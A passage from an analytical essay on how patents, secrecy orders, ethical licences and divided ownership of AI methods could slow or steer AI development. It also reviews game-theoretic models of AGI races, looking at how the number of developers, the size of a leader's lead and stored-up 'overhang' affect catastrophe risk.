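Gerard Philips and his father founded their light-bulb company in the Netherlands in 1891. The country had abolished patents in 1869 and did not bring them back until 1912, so the company could copy the best foreign designs without paying anyone. It needed permission only when it sold bulbs in countries where the inventors had patents.

The internet makes it easier to sell services from abroad, but using a foreign server doesn't always avoid an American patent. Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone, routed its customers' emails through a relay in Canada. In 2005 an American appeals court held that the company did not infringe patent claims on a *method*, because one step took place in Canada. It could still infringe claims on a *system*, because its customers controlled the system and benefited from it in the United States. A developer that served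 Americans from Canadian data centres might likewise avoid some of a patent's claims but still infringe others.

Moving also takes time when the work needs a large data centre. A developer can rent one abroad in months if capacity is available, but building one takes a year or two. If the owner is a government that restricts chip exports, it may have forbidden the move.

### Designing a substitute

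James Watt had to invent around someone else's patent. In 1780 James Pickard patented the use of a crank to turn a steam engine's up-and-down motion into rotation. Watt's firm replaced the crank with a pair of gears, one of which circled the other like a planet, and patented this design within about a year. The gears were more complicated than a crank, and the firm went back to cranks after Pickard's patent expired.

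George Westinghouse designed around a patent when he won the contract to light the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Edison's patent, which General Electric owned, covered a lamp with a one-piece sealed glass bulb. Westinghouse's engineers instead closed the bulb with a removable stopper, and they produced about 250,000 lamps in time. The bulbs leaked and burned out sooner, but they lasted long enough for the fair. A temporary substitute may be enough for a developer if the patent will soon expire or a court might strike it down.

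Replacing a whole technical standard takes longer. HEVC, a video-compression standard from 2013, had so many patent owners that they formed three competing pools, and some owners joined none. In 2015, Google, Netflix, Amazon and other companies set up an alliance to develop a royalty-free alternative, AV1, which they released in 2018. A year later, Sisvel, a licensing company, announced a pool of patents that it said AV1 infringed. The alliance avoided most of the royalties, but developing AV1 took three years, during which people kept watching video in older formats.

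AI has already made it much cheaper to write substitute software. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that sixteen copies of the company's Claude model, working in parallel, had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, for about $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel, although the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the established compiler GCC. A month later the maintainer of chardet, a tool that detects how a text file encodes its characters, used Claude to rewrite the program and released the new version under a less restrictive licence. Chardet's original author objected that the rewrite was not independent of the old code.

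Both cases involve copyright, which does not protect what a program does. An AI that rewrites a patented training method in new code does not avoid the patent, because the new code still performs the method. It has to find a procedure that falls outside every claim in the patent and trains a model nearly as well. AI can read the claims and propose hundreds of alternatives in a day, but somebody then has to train models to find out which of them work.

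Suppose finding a substitute costs $50 million: $10 million for researchers' time and $40 million for test runs. If AI cut the cost of researchers' time by 90%, the total would fall only to $41 million. If AI also chose candidates well enough to halve the number of test runs, the total would fall to $21 million. The most the patent owner could charge would fall too, even if the developer never built the substitute. These figures are invented, but they show why AI lowers the price of an ordinary blocking patent less than that of rewriting code.

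Patent owners can also use AI to draft more claims, including claims on likely substitutes, as long as their original application described what they claim. Developers can respond by using AI to search old papers in every language for evidence that the invention was not new. Developers probably gain more from AI than owners do, because a patent's description is fixed on the day of filing, while the search for substitutes can keep improving. American law requires a human inventor, so a developer might be unable to patent a substitute that AI designed by itself, but would still be free to use it.

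### Infringing first

A company can also ignore the patent and fight any lawsuit later. Suppose waiting a year for permission would cost a developer $5 billion in profit, while going ahead carries a 50% chance of a $2 billion judgment. American courts can triple damages for deliberate infringement, but that would raise the expected cost to only $3 billion, so the developer would still do better by going ahead.

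Research in Motion paid $612.5 million in March 2006 to settle the BlackBerry patent case. It settled even though the patent office had provisionally rejected several of the patents, because the trial judge was considering an order that could have shut down most of its American service. Two months later, the Supreme Court's *eBay* decision made it much harder for companies that only license patents to obtain such orders. Research in Motion might have paid far less if it had waited.

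Kodak began selling instant cameras in 1976, and Polaroid, a direct competitor that owned patents on the technology, sued within days. Kodak kept selling the cameras for almost ten years, until a court ordered it out of the business in January 1986. The order left millions of customers with no film for their cameras, and in 1991 Kodak paid Polaroid $925 million for the infringement.

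## Using patents and licences on purpose to slow or steer AI

Polaroid used its patents to force Kodak out of instant photography because it wanted the customers. A few people have suggested using patents the same way to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

The most ambitious version, proposed on a forum in 2012, was to patent every conceivable design for a general AI in every country that grants patents, and to license none of them until the technology was safe. The person who proposed it listed many flaws in the idea, and posted it partly so that anyone who thought of it later would find the list.

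Two of those flaws rest on legal mistakes. The contributor believed that American patents expire after 14 years. That was then the term of a design patent, which covers only how a product looks, whereas a patent on an invention lasts twenty years from filing. The contributor had also heard that only the best of several designs can be patented, which would leave everyone free to build the inferior and perhaps less safe ones. The patent office doesn't rank designs, so an activist could patent a good design and several worse ones. Each invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and the application must enable a skilled reader to make and use it, as Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) explain in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*.

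A bigger obstacle is that a patent must describe an invention well enough for others in the field to make it, and nobody yet knows how to build general AI. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because Amgen had identified only 26 of them and left readers to find the rest largely by trial and error. A claim to every possible general AI would fail for the same reason. An activist can patent particular techniques, but developers can look for others.

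*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a later forum post, proposes more narrowly that an expert invent a harmful but profitable technique before anyone else, patent it, and sue whoever uses it. One example in the post is an animal lover who patents the battery cage and denies it to farms for twenty years. Its AI example is FlashAttention, a 2022 method that speeds up transformers by accessing a chip's slower memory less often. If losing such a method doubled the cost of training, a developer would fall about six months behind, the same delay as from lacking an equally valuable secret. This assumes that the patent was valid, that the developer obeyed it, and that nobody found another way to get the same speed.

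The post also suggests that a charity could buy patents from sympathetic inventors. This would reveal nothing new, since the patents are already public, but the charity would often have to outbid the industry. In 2011 a group including Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for about 6,000 patents and patent applications from Nortel, a bankrupt telecoms company.

### Objections to an activist patent

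An American patent application normally becomes public eighteen months after filing, so patenting a technique also discloses it. If an activist is *g* years ahead of everyone else, developers who obey the patent could lose up to *20 − g* years, but anyone beyond its reach gets the technique *g − 1.5* years early. That is six months early if the activist is two years ahead, and eight and a half years early if the activist is ten years ahead. The 2012 contributor worried that the beneficiaries would be military programmes and countries that ignore patents.

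One reply in the later discussion was that an activist could patent many plausible ideas without doing any research or building anything, then sue if a developer made one of them work. American law allows patents on inventions that nobody has built, but the description must enable a skilled reader to build them. An idea too vague to help a developer therefore usually can't be patented.

A commenter also warned that a campaign of activist lawsuits might lead AI companies to build up defensive patents on methods they now keep secret, which changed the author's mind about using the strategy against AI risk. The argument has a gap, because defensive patents are no use against an activist with no products. But developers would have another reason to disclose their methods, since secrecy doesn't reliably prevent someone else from patenting them. A worried developer might file for a patent or publish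 first, and either would help the companies that are behind.

Infringement is also hard to detect, as it is for any patent on a training method. In another forum discussion, a participant who held software patents advised choosing inventions that are easy to spot in use and hard to work around. Visible applications, such as a translation service, would be easy to spot. But the participant saw no reason to think AI safety researchers would be especially good at predicting applications.

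The participant also pointed out that if AI advanced very quickly, the important events would be over before the litigation ended. Money is another obstacle, though the patents themselves are fairly cheap to keep. At the 2020 fees that Calvin and Leung list, a small organisation would pay $6,300 to maintain an American patent for its full term, or $6.3 million for a thousand patents. But a commenter on the later post thought the lawsuits would require a fund of hundreds of millions of dollars, which the post's author hoped philanthropists would provide.

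Even a well-funded activist who wanted to stop a developer could not settle for money, as patent assertion companies do, because the settlement would give the developer permission to use the technique. The activist would need a court order under the *eBay* test. Never having licensed anyone would help, but the activist would also have to persuade the judge that the public is better off without the product, which is much the same argument that a campaigner for regulation has to win. Many other countries also allow compulsory licences when an owner leaves an invention unused for several years, as an activist would do on purpose.

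Using patents to slow AI would stop law-abiding developers first. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* replies that American patents still matter while the United States leads in research. But that lead over Chinese developers is about seven months, so the patents would delay the technology by only that long.

One commenter was uncomfortable that the post resembled gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a virus more dangerous to study it. The author replied that somebody will probably invent a profitable technology anyway, whereas gain-of-function research depends on grants and academic approval. If so, inventing the technology early does less harm. But the same profits would encourage developers to find a substitute for whatever the activist had patented.

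### A secret patent on the chain reaction

In 1934, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases the particle that triggers the next. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a history website, he wanted to prevent harmful uses and offered the patent to the British government free of charge so that secrecy law would protect it. The War Office refused in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted a few months later.

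The website overstates this by calling it a patent on the atomic bomb. Szilard didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and his published specification relied on heavier forms of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist. Perrin (1949), an official in the British atomic energy programme, wrote to him that the patent would be invalid and therefore didn't interest the government.

The Admiralty kept the document secret until 1949, but this delayed nobody. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938 without needing Szilard's idea. Early in 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to withhold its results on the neutrons that fission releases, but the group published them. Szilard could keep his own work secret, but he could not control what others discovered independently. In the United States, the government was still holding up one of his applications, "Chain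 Reactions", when the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to him about it. The patent office had found the invention patentable but could not issue the patent until the government declassified it.

### Secrecy by order

The American government can impose this kind of secrecy on applicants who don't want it. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold publication and the patent. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it, as USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025) explains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that an order can cover an invention that a private company developed and owns by itself. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 orders were in force. The government had imposed 356 of them that year, up from 45 in 2020, according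 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross studied the more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the United States issued on patent applications during the Second World War. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret applications, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in print once the government lifted the orders in 1945. Gross found no such jump for words from applications that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret.

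The orders also held back later work. Inventors were less likely to build on patents that had stayed secret for a long time. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Chemicals that first appeared in secret applications were less likely to be on sale until the late 1940s.

Secrecy orders are the best evidence that officials can slow a technology through the patent system, but officials did so by withholding patents rather than enforcing them. A secrecy order would keep an activist's invention from being published, but it would also leave the activist without a patent to enforce. The government also needs a patent application to act on, and an AI company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never files one for them.

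### A patent application meant to shock

In December 1997 Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on *chimeras*, creatures grown from a mixture of human and animal embryo cells. He did not intend to make any. *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* (Weiss, 1998) reported that Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin wanted to stop others from using the technique and to make the patent office and the courts reconsider patents on living things. They could sue commercial users if they won the patent, and would have a ruling against owning such creatures if they lost.

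The patent office rejected the application in 1999, partly because the claims covered a human being, as BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999) reported. Newman tried narrower versions. One claim, quoted in Patently-O's *USPTO* (2005), covered embryos that combined human cells with those of a non-primate animal. The office turned him down again in February 2005, which BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* called "a victory of sorts".

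In PBS's *Extended Interview*, Newman said he would have refused to license the patent but probably couldn't have stopped some scientific uses. He thought the application had served its purpose by drawing attention to the issue, and estimated that about fifty law review articles had discussed it. In 2011 Congress passed a lasting ban on patents covering human organisms.

The rejection meant nobody could patent these chimeras, but it didn't stop anyone from trying to make them. In 2021 a team of Chinese and American researchers reported growing monkey embryos containing human cells for up to 20 days. Newman could accept losing because he objected to patents on life as well as to the creatures. An activist who wants to stop an AI technique can't accept losing, because a failed application that has been published discloses the technique without giving the activist any right to block its use.

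### Conditions instead of a ban

An owner can also license a technology on certain conditions. Blocking a technology requires closing every route to it, but a developer will accept a condition whenever obeying it costs less than the alternatives. For example, a developer that could work around a patent for $20 million, or infringe it at an expected cost of $15 million, would accept safety rules that cost it up to $15 million. The owner could therefore get it to run tests or publish a risk report, but not to pause for a year, which would cost it more than that.

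A developer that needs rights from several owners has to meet the strictest owner's conditions, but if the rights are substitutes for one another, it can choose the most lenient owner. Fragmented ownership therefore helps a cautious owner only where developers need all of the rights, and most AI methods have substitutes.

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a system of conditional licences in *Science* in 2023. It relies on *copyleft*, which lets anyone reuse a work but requires them to apply the same licence terms to what they make from it. Schmit and Wagner describe the plan in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). Developers would share models and datasets freely, and users would have to follow ethical rules, such as disclosing risks, labelling deepfakes and reporting bias. A quasi-governmental body would collect the enforcement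 rights under these licences and could fine offenders or recall harmful models. Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good" and expect it to adapt faster than legislation, but leave open who would run it and who would write the rules.

American courts enforce conditions in copyleft-style licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that a company could infringe copyright by ignoring the terms attached to free software for model railways. Gathering the enforcement rights in a new body would be harder. In 2013 another appeals court threw out cases brought by Righthaven, a company that sued over newspaper articles, because the newspaper had kept real control of the copyrights and given Righthaven little more than the right to sue. The new body would need to own and control the copyrights or get its powers from Congress.

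A licence also binds only people who need it. If training on a dataset is fair use, a developer that lawfully obtained the data can ignore conditions that rest on copyright alone. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, by Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, proposes a licence that would extend copyleft terms from open-source code to the models trained on it, and this licence would have the same weakness.

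Schmit and Wagner argue that companies would find it harder to stay outside the system as more developers joined, because they would miss out on the shared models and data. This is plausible for small companies, but the best models are closed, and a company that already leads the open developers by several months loses little by staying out. A sceptical forum reader predicted that the enforcer would destroy start-ups while large companies fought it off. Ross Intelligence closed under the cost of defending itself, which suggests this risk is real.

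A single company can already refuse to license its patents to, say, makers of autonomous weapons. Calvin and Leung suggest that AI developers could agree on ethical standards together and license their pooled patents only to companies that commit to them. Membership of the pool could also depend on following the standards. As a precedent, Calvin and Leung cite the patent pools that standards organisations use.

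Some companies already attach a different kind of condition, meant to protect themselves. Google lets others use certain patents if they promise not to sue it over patents. Facebook tried to add a term to React, its popular open-source software, that would take the licence away from any user who sued Facebook over patents. It gave up after developers objected. This suggests that users resist even conditions that most of them would never break.

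How much a pool's members could demand depends on how much its patents are worth to outsiders. A developer loses little by being left out of the Shared AI License Foundation. The members of a pool that included Google's transformer patents could demand more if they were willing to enforce them.

### What gene-editing licences achieved

Biology has gone further with ethical licences. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scheinerman and Sherkow report that it forbids its licensees to work on several controversial uses, including editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit, making crops with sterile seeds, and building *gene drives*, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, proposed using gene-drive patents similarly, by suing only people who used the technology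 unethically.

Large companies have accepted such terms. In 2016 the seed company Monsanto took a licence that ruled out gene drives and sterile seeds. But Monsanto had already publicly promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, so that condition added little. The ban on editing embryos did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice, not for infringing a patent.

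The licences have probably discouraged some commercial projects, though no public record of enforcement shows how many. Scheinerman and Sherkow's main concern is that private owners chose these limits without consulting the public and could quickly reverse them. Meta has already relaxed a limit of this kind on AI. The licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies. The prohibition also did not stop researchers linked to the Chinese army, who in 2024 described a military chatbot they had built from a Llama model.

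### When owners refuse together

An American patent owner that acts alone in refusing to license a rival usually runs little legal risk, and patent law expressly provides that such a refusal is not misuse. Several owners that agree to refuse run more risk, because the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competing developers jointly deny another company something it needs, a court may treat this as a *group boycott*. Calvin and Leung warn that a patent pool with ethical conditions would need to be careful not to break this law.

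Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under US antitrust law. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs, and said the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying was also unlawful. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because it would not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

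The closest precedent is a 1969 case in which the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a royalty-free patent cross-licensing agreement to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to end the arrangement. A 2026 antitrust suit over an alleged deal to slow AI development raises a related issue.

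Calvin and Leung note that a pool is easier to organise when a few companies dominate the industry. But that dominance also makes it easier for an excluded rival to show that it was harmed. The members could reduce the risk by publishing their standards, admitting anyone who meets them, and letting an independent body judge compliance. Each member should also stay free to license its own patents separately. The members could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, as the organisers of DVD patent pools did in the late 1990s.

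A requirement to test models before release would be easier to defend than an agreement not to train larger models, because the agreement directly limits what competitors produce. If a court found the agreement unlawful, a developer it harmed could recover three times its losses.

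## What divided ownership does to the race between developers

Dividing ownership of AI's ingredients tends to slow every developer that needs all of them, because each has to bargain, pay or wait. But splitting the industry among more developers can speed them up. If ten companies are racing to build the same AI instead of two, they may hurry more and spend less on making it safe.

Divided ownership can affect the race through blocking rights, which can change how many developers compete, how much money each has, and how far ahead the leader is.

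### Why more firms may spend less on safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

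They found that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe once someone builds it. They also found that firms expect to gain from someone achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them. If there are more, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win.

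A simpler race, with invented payoffs, gives the same pattern. Suppose *n* firms have equal budgets, and each spends a share *x* on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed. If it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1. When every firm chooses *x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)*, none can gain by changing its own spending, and each firm's expected payoff is *(3 − n)/(3n − 1)*.

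With two firms, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each firm expects to gain 0.20. With three, the risk is 25% and each expects to break even, so three is the critical number. With four, the risk is 27% and each expects to lose 0.09. A firm that quit while the other three carried on as before would expect to lose 0.27, so each stays in the race even though all four would prefer that nobody raced. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two rival countries. A catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each compares going first with waiting.

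In an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level. *Enmity*, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

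If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams also increase the risk when every team knows every team's capability.

The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

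### When extra rivals make the race safer

A year before the AGI paper, one of its three authors published a model in which additional players reduce the danger (Polborn 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but if any player loosens its restrictions beyond some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

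The most reckless player therefore sets the risk for all. A player that is more cautious makes nobody safer and hurts its own chances, so everyone ends up with the same restrictions. The player who most wants to win determines how loose they are. A single developer would be careful, and the risk is highest with two. Beyond two, each additional player makes the others more careful, as long as even the player keenest to win would refuse a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. This is because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills.

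The simple race above can show where the disagreement comes from. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only whose AGI can cause a catastrophe.

| Firms | Risk if only the winner's AGI can cause a catastrophe | Risk if the most reckless firm's AGI can, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% |

If only the winner's system is dangerous, a firm in a field of ten has a one-in-ten chance that its own carelessness will matter. It therefore risks little by being careless, and risks less as the field grows. If a loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, a firm's carelessness endangers it whether or not it wins.

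*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) criticises the earlier model of Armstrong and colleagues for treating the winner as the only source of risk. Polborn's assumption is more realistic on this point, because companies that come second still release powerful systems.

But Polborn also assumes that all the players face the same unknown limit, so ten equally cautious developers are no more dangerous than one. Real developers can make different mistakes, and each new developer may add a danger of its own. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that every additional AI laboratory brings a fixed amount of hazard. Each laboratory could then become more cautious as others joined, but the total risk still rose with each laboratory added, from one to five.

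Polborn's result is also weaker than his formula suggests. In one of his examples, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and looser restrictions greatly improve a player's chance of winning. The formula puts the risk at 42% with two players and 21% with ten. However, it only ensures that no player would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly. With ten players, one that loosened them by a tenth would raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 66% while adding about two percentage points of risk. The player would gain from this, so the others could not rely on its restraint. If the restrictions have to be loose enough that nobody would gain from a change like this, the risk with ten players is about 34%. Extra players still reduce the risk in this example, but by much less than the formula implies.

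Overall, more developers probably make the race more dangerous, though not for every reason people give. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead a firm to release its AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or to hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

### Fewer developers, with less money

Divided ownership of the ingredients can reduce the number of developers. A small company may close because it can't afford a lawsuit, as Ross Intelligence did, or it may lack the staff to search for several missing secrets at once. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors makes the race safer. In Polborn's model, it makes the race more dangerous unless only one developer is left. In practice, the companies that legal costs drive out are mostly too small to lead the race, so their departure may not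 change the leaders' behaviour much.

Licence fees also leave the firms that stay in the race with less money to spend on speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then pursue both speed and safety. So a royalty on every developer would delay AGI however many firms there were, but if there were few, it could make AGI more dangerous when it came. It is hard to tell which side of the critical number today's industry is on, because that number depends on how likely and how bad the firms think a catastrophe would be.

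Secret know-how gives developers another reason to race. Gan modelled three laboratories going through a *takeoff period*, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories take 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. They would slow to the same pace without the rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying and each would bear the full danger of its own research. These figures rest on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at racing speed, so they illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

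Bostrom expected openness to have the opposite effect. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader is only slightly ahead and can't pause without being overtaken. In Gan's version nobody can be overtaken, because no laboratory does private research. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with a lag, leaves some research secret and helps foreign rivals. These facts make Bostrom's picture more realistic for partial openness. Secrecy therefore gives the leader time by keeping it further ahead, but it also preserves the prize that makes developers hurry.

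Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that reach a point where each wants to stop, but only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out slowly enough, both may continue until there is a disaster. A company that treats its training runs as trade secrets cannot easily prove that it has stopped. A court order against a developer is at least public, although a rival may expect it to be lifted or overturned.

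### A one-year lead cut to four months

Blocking rights rarely delay every developer equally. An American patent restricts a company in California more than one in Beijing, much as patents on lithium iron phosphate batteries held back manufacturers in North America more than those in China. These rights also restrict companies more than governments, since the American government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Export controls on chips, by contrast, delay Chinese developers who were already behind.

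Suppose the leader would finish *L* months before its closest rival. If blocking rights delay the leader by *d₁* months and the rival by *d₂*, the lead becomes *L + d₂ − d₁*. In the table, the initial lead is twelve months and the added delay is eight months.

| Who is delayed | Leader's AI works in | Rival's AI works in | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Both | Month 8 | Month 20 | 12 months |
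| Only the leader | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Only the rival | Month 0 | Month 20 | 20 months |

Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six more months to design, install and test controls after the rest of its AI is working. With no delay, the leader in the table could do all of this work and release its AI in month 6, still six months ahead of its rival. If a block delays only the leader, the leader needs until month 14, but its rival is ready in month 12. The leader can cut the safety work from six months to four, or finish the work and let the rival go first. Either way, powerful AI arrives in about month 12, six months later than it would have without the block.

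A blocked leader could use the eight months of delay for safety research, some of which can be done before the final system exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI systems can help with this research, and the leader could use its existing models for it while it waited. Racing gives systems at each level of capability less time to contribute before more powerful ones replace them. The delay would help least with controls that depend on the details of the finished system, which is the case that worried Bostrom. A company in a patent dispute may also prefer to have its researchers work on getting around the patent.

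In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.9 means a 10% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk. The model measures leads in capability, not months, but a shorter lead in months would also raise the risk.

The rise is so steep partly because the slightest advantage guarantees victory in this model. Emery and colleagues made the winner depend partly on luck and found that races were generally safer when small leads were less decisive. In their model, rivals may still cut corners when they learn they are close, and they compete less when they learn they are far apart.

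A smaller gap can also reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker state tends to hold back, and the danger increases when it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the weaker state is close behind, it may gamble on an unsafe version as its only chance of winning, and catching up removes the need to do so.

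So a patent that slowed only American developers could make a hostile rival less desperate, though it would also leave the leader less time. This benefit is unreliable, because the same patent would help a distant rival get close enough to start gambling, and nobody can measure hostility or capability well enough to know which is happening.

A block on one developer might also slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. A court order might work like such a commitment, since the developer can't simply change its mind. But the order doesn't require the developer to spend anything on safety, and the developer will want to catch up when it ends. Gan found that restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than the same restraint by all laboratories, because its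 rivals slow down less than it does. Under his main assumptions, they don't respond at all to small changes.

If divided ownership blocks companies but not a state, the outcome also depends on how cautious the state is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can make the race safer. But states in a serious rivalry have not always been cautious. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of accidental war.

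Uneven blocking by patents is mostly hypothetical for now, since no patent is known to be holding back all the leading American developers. But a delay of about seven months that affected only American developers would erase their average lead over Chinese developers.

### Insights that pile up behind a block

Another worry is that a block would only delay progress, because researchers may keep making discoveries that nobody can legally combine. Once the rights lapse or someone ignores them, AI would improve in one jump, leaving little time to find and fix problems in systems of intermediate ability. People who write about pausing AI call such stored-up progress an *overhang*, though they usually apply the term to chips rather than ideas.

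Suppose ten blocked insights would each double the efficiency of training, and their effects multiply. Combining them would make training 1,024 times more efficient. Training computation grows about fourfold a year, so this would equal five years of growth at once. If the same ten became available one at a time over ten years, each would add about six months' worth of growth, too little to be noticed as a jump.

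A large jump can happen only if the insights are worth much more together than apart, somebody knows how each one works but can't use them together, chips and data remain plentiful, and the blocks end at about the same time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that stored-up progress doesn't matter if the restriction is stable and nobody can evade it. Patents can't meet this condition because they expire.

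A jump is more plausible after a block on methods than after a general pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post, argues that a pause would also reduce investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, which would slow the recovery. The post says a sharp jump would be less surprising if the pause held back a single input while everything else advanced. A block on methods comes close to this, since developers would keep building data centres and hiring. In a reply, a reader imagined three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, arriving during a three-year pause, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing when the pause ended.

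Developers blocked by a patent would still train models with the methods they could use, and the owner of each insight would use its own. Much of the insights' value would therefore already be in use before the block ended, and ending it would add only the gain from combining them. That gain may be smaller than multiplying their separate effects would suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the effects of training improvements overlap.

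A growing supply of computing also offsets part of a delay while the delay is under way. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing spent on research takes about 22 months to get through the takeoff period, instead of 18. It loses only four months because it has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. A developer blocked from using a method could catch up gradually in the same way, so its progress would jump less when the delay ended.

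A jump is also less likely because most rights end at different times. Patents expire on different dates, which competitors can look up years in advance, and secrets leak separately. But a government could remove many blocks at once, as the US Navy did for radio during the First World War. A sudden release would most likely come from a merger of leading AI companies or a state project that took over their research. Either could bring together secrets as well as patents, and would give one developer the combined insights.

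A single missing insight could matter more than a large collection of others. Bostrom considered a case in which chips are already plentiful and one last algorithmic invention starts an explosive rise in AI's abilities. If a patent or secret held back that invention for several years, chips would accumulate and the eventual jump in abilities would be larger. But one owner would control the invention and could use it at any time.

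There is little historical evidence for a jump after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that there is a good precedent, in which a technology's key input kept growing until an outside pause stopped it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for comparable cases and acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI would grow extremely fast after a pause. The patent cases are not exact parallels, but they also show no sudden leaps. The great improvement in Cornish steam engines, for example, came more than a decade after Watt's patent expired.

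Safety research can also accumulate during a block. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Someone who then combined the blocked insights would at least start with better safety methods, though nobody would have tested them on the combined system.

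## Whether delay of this kind would be good

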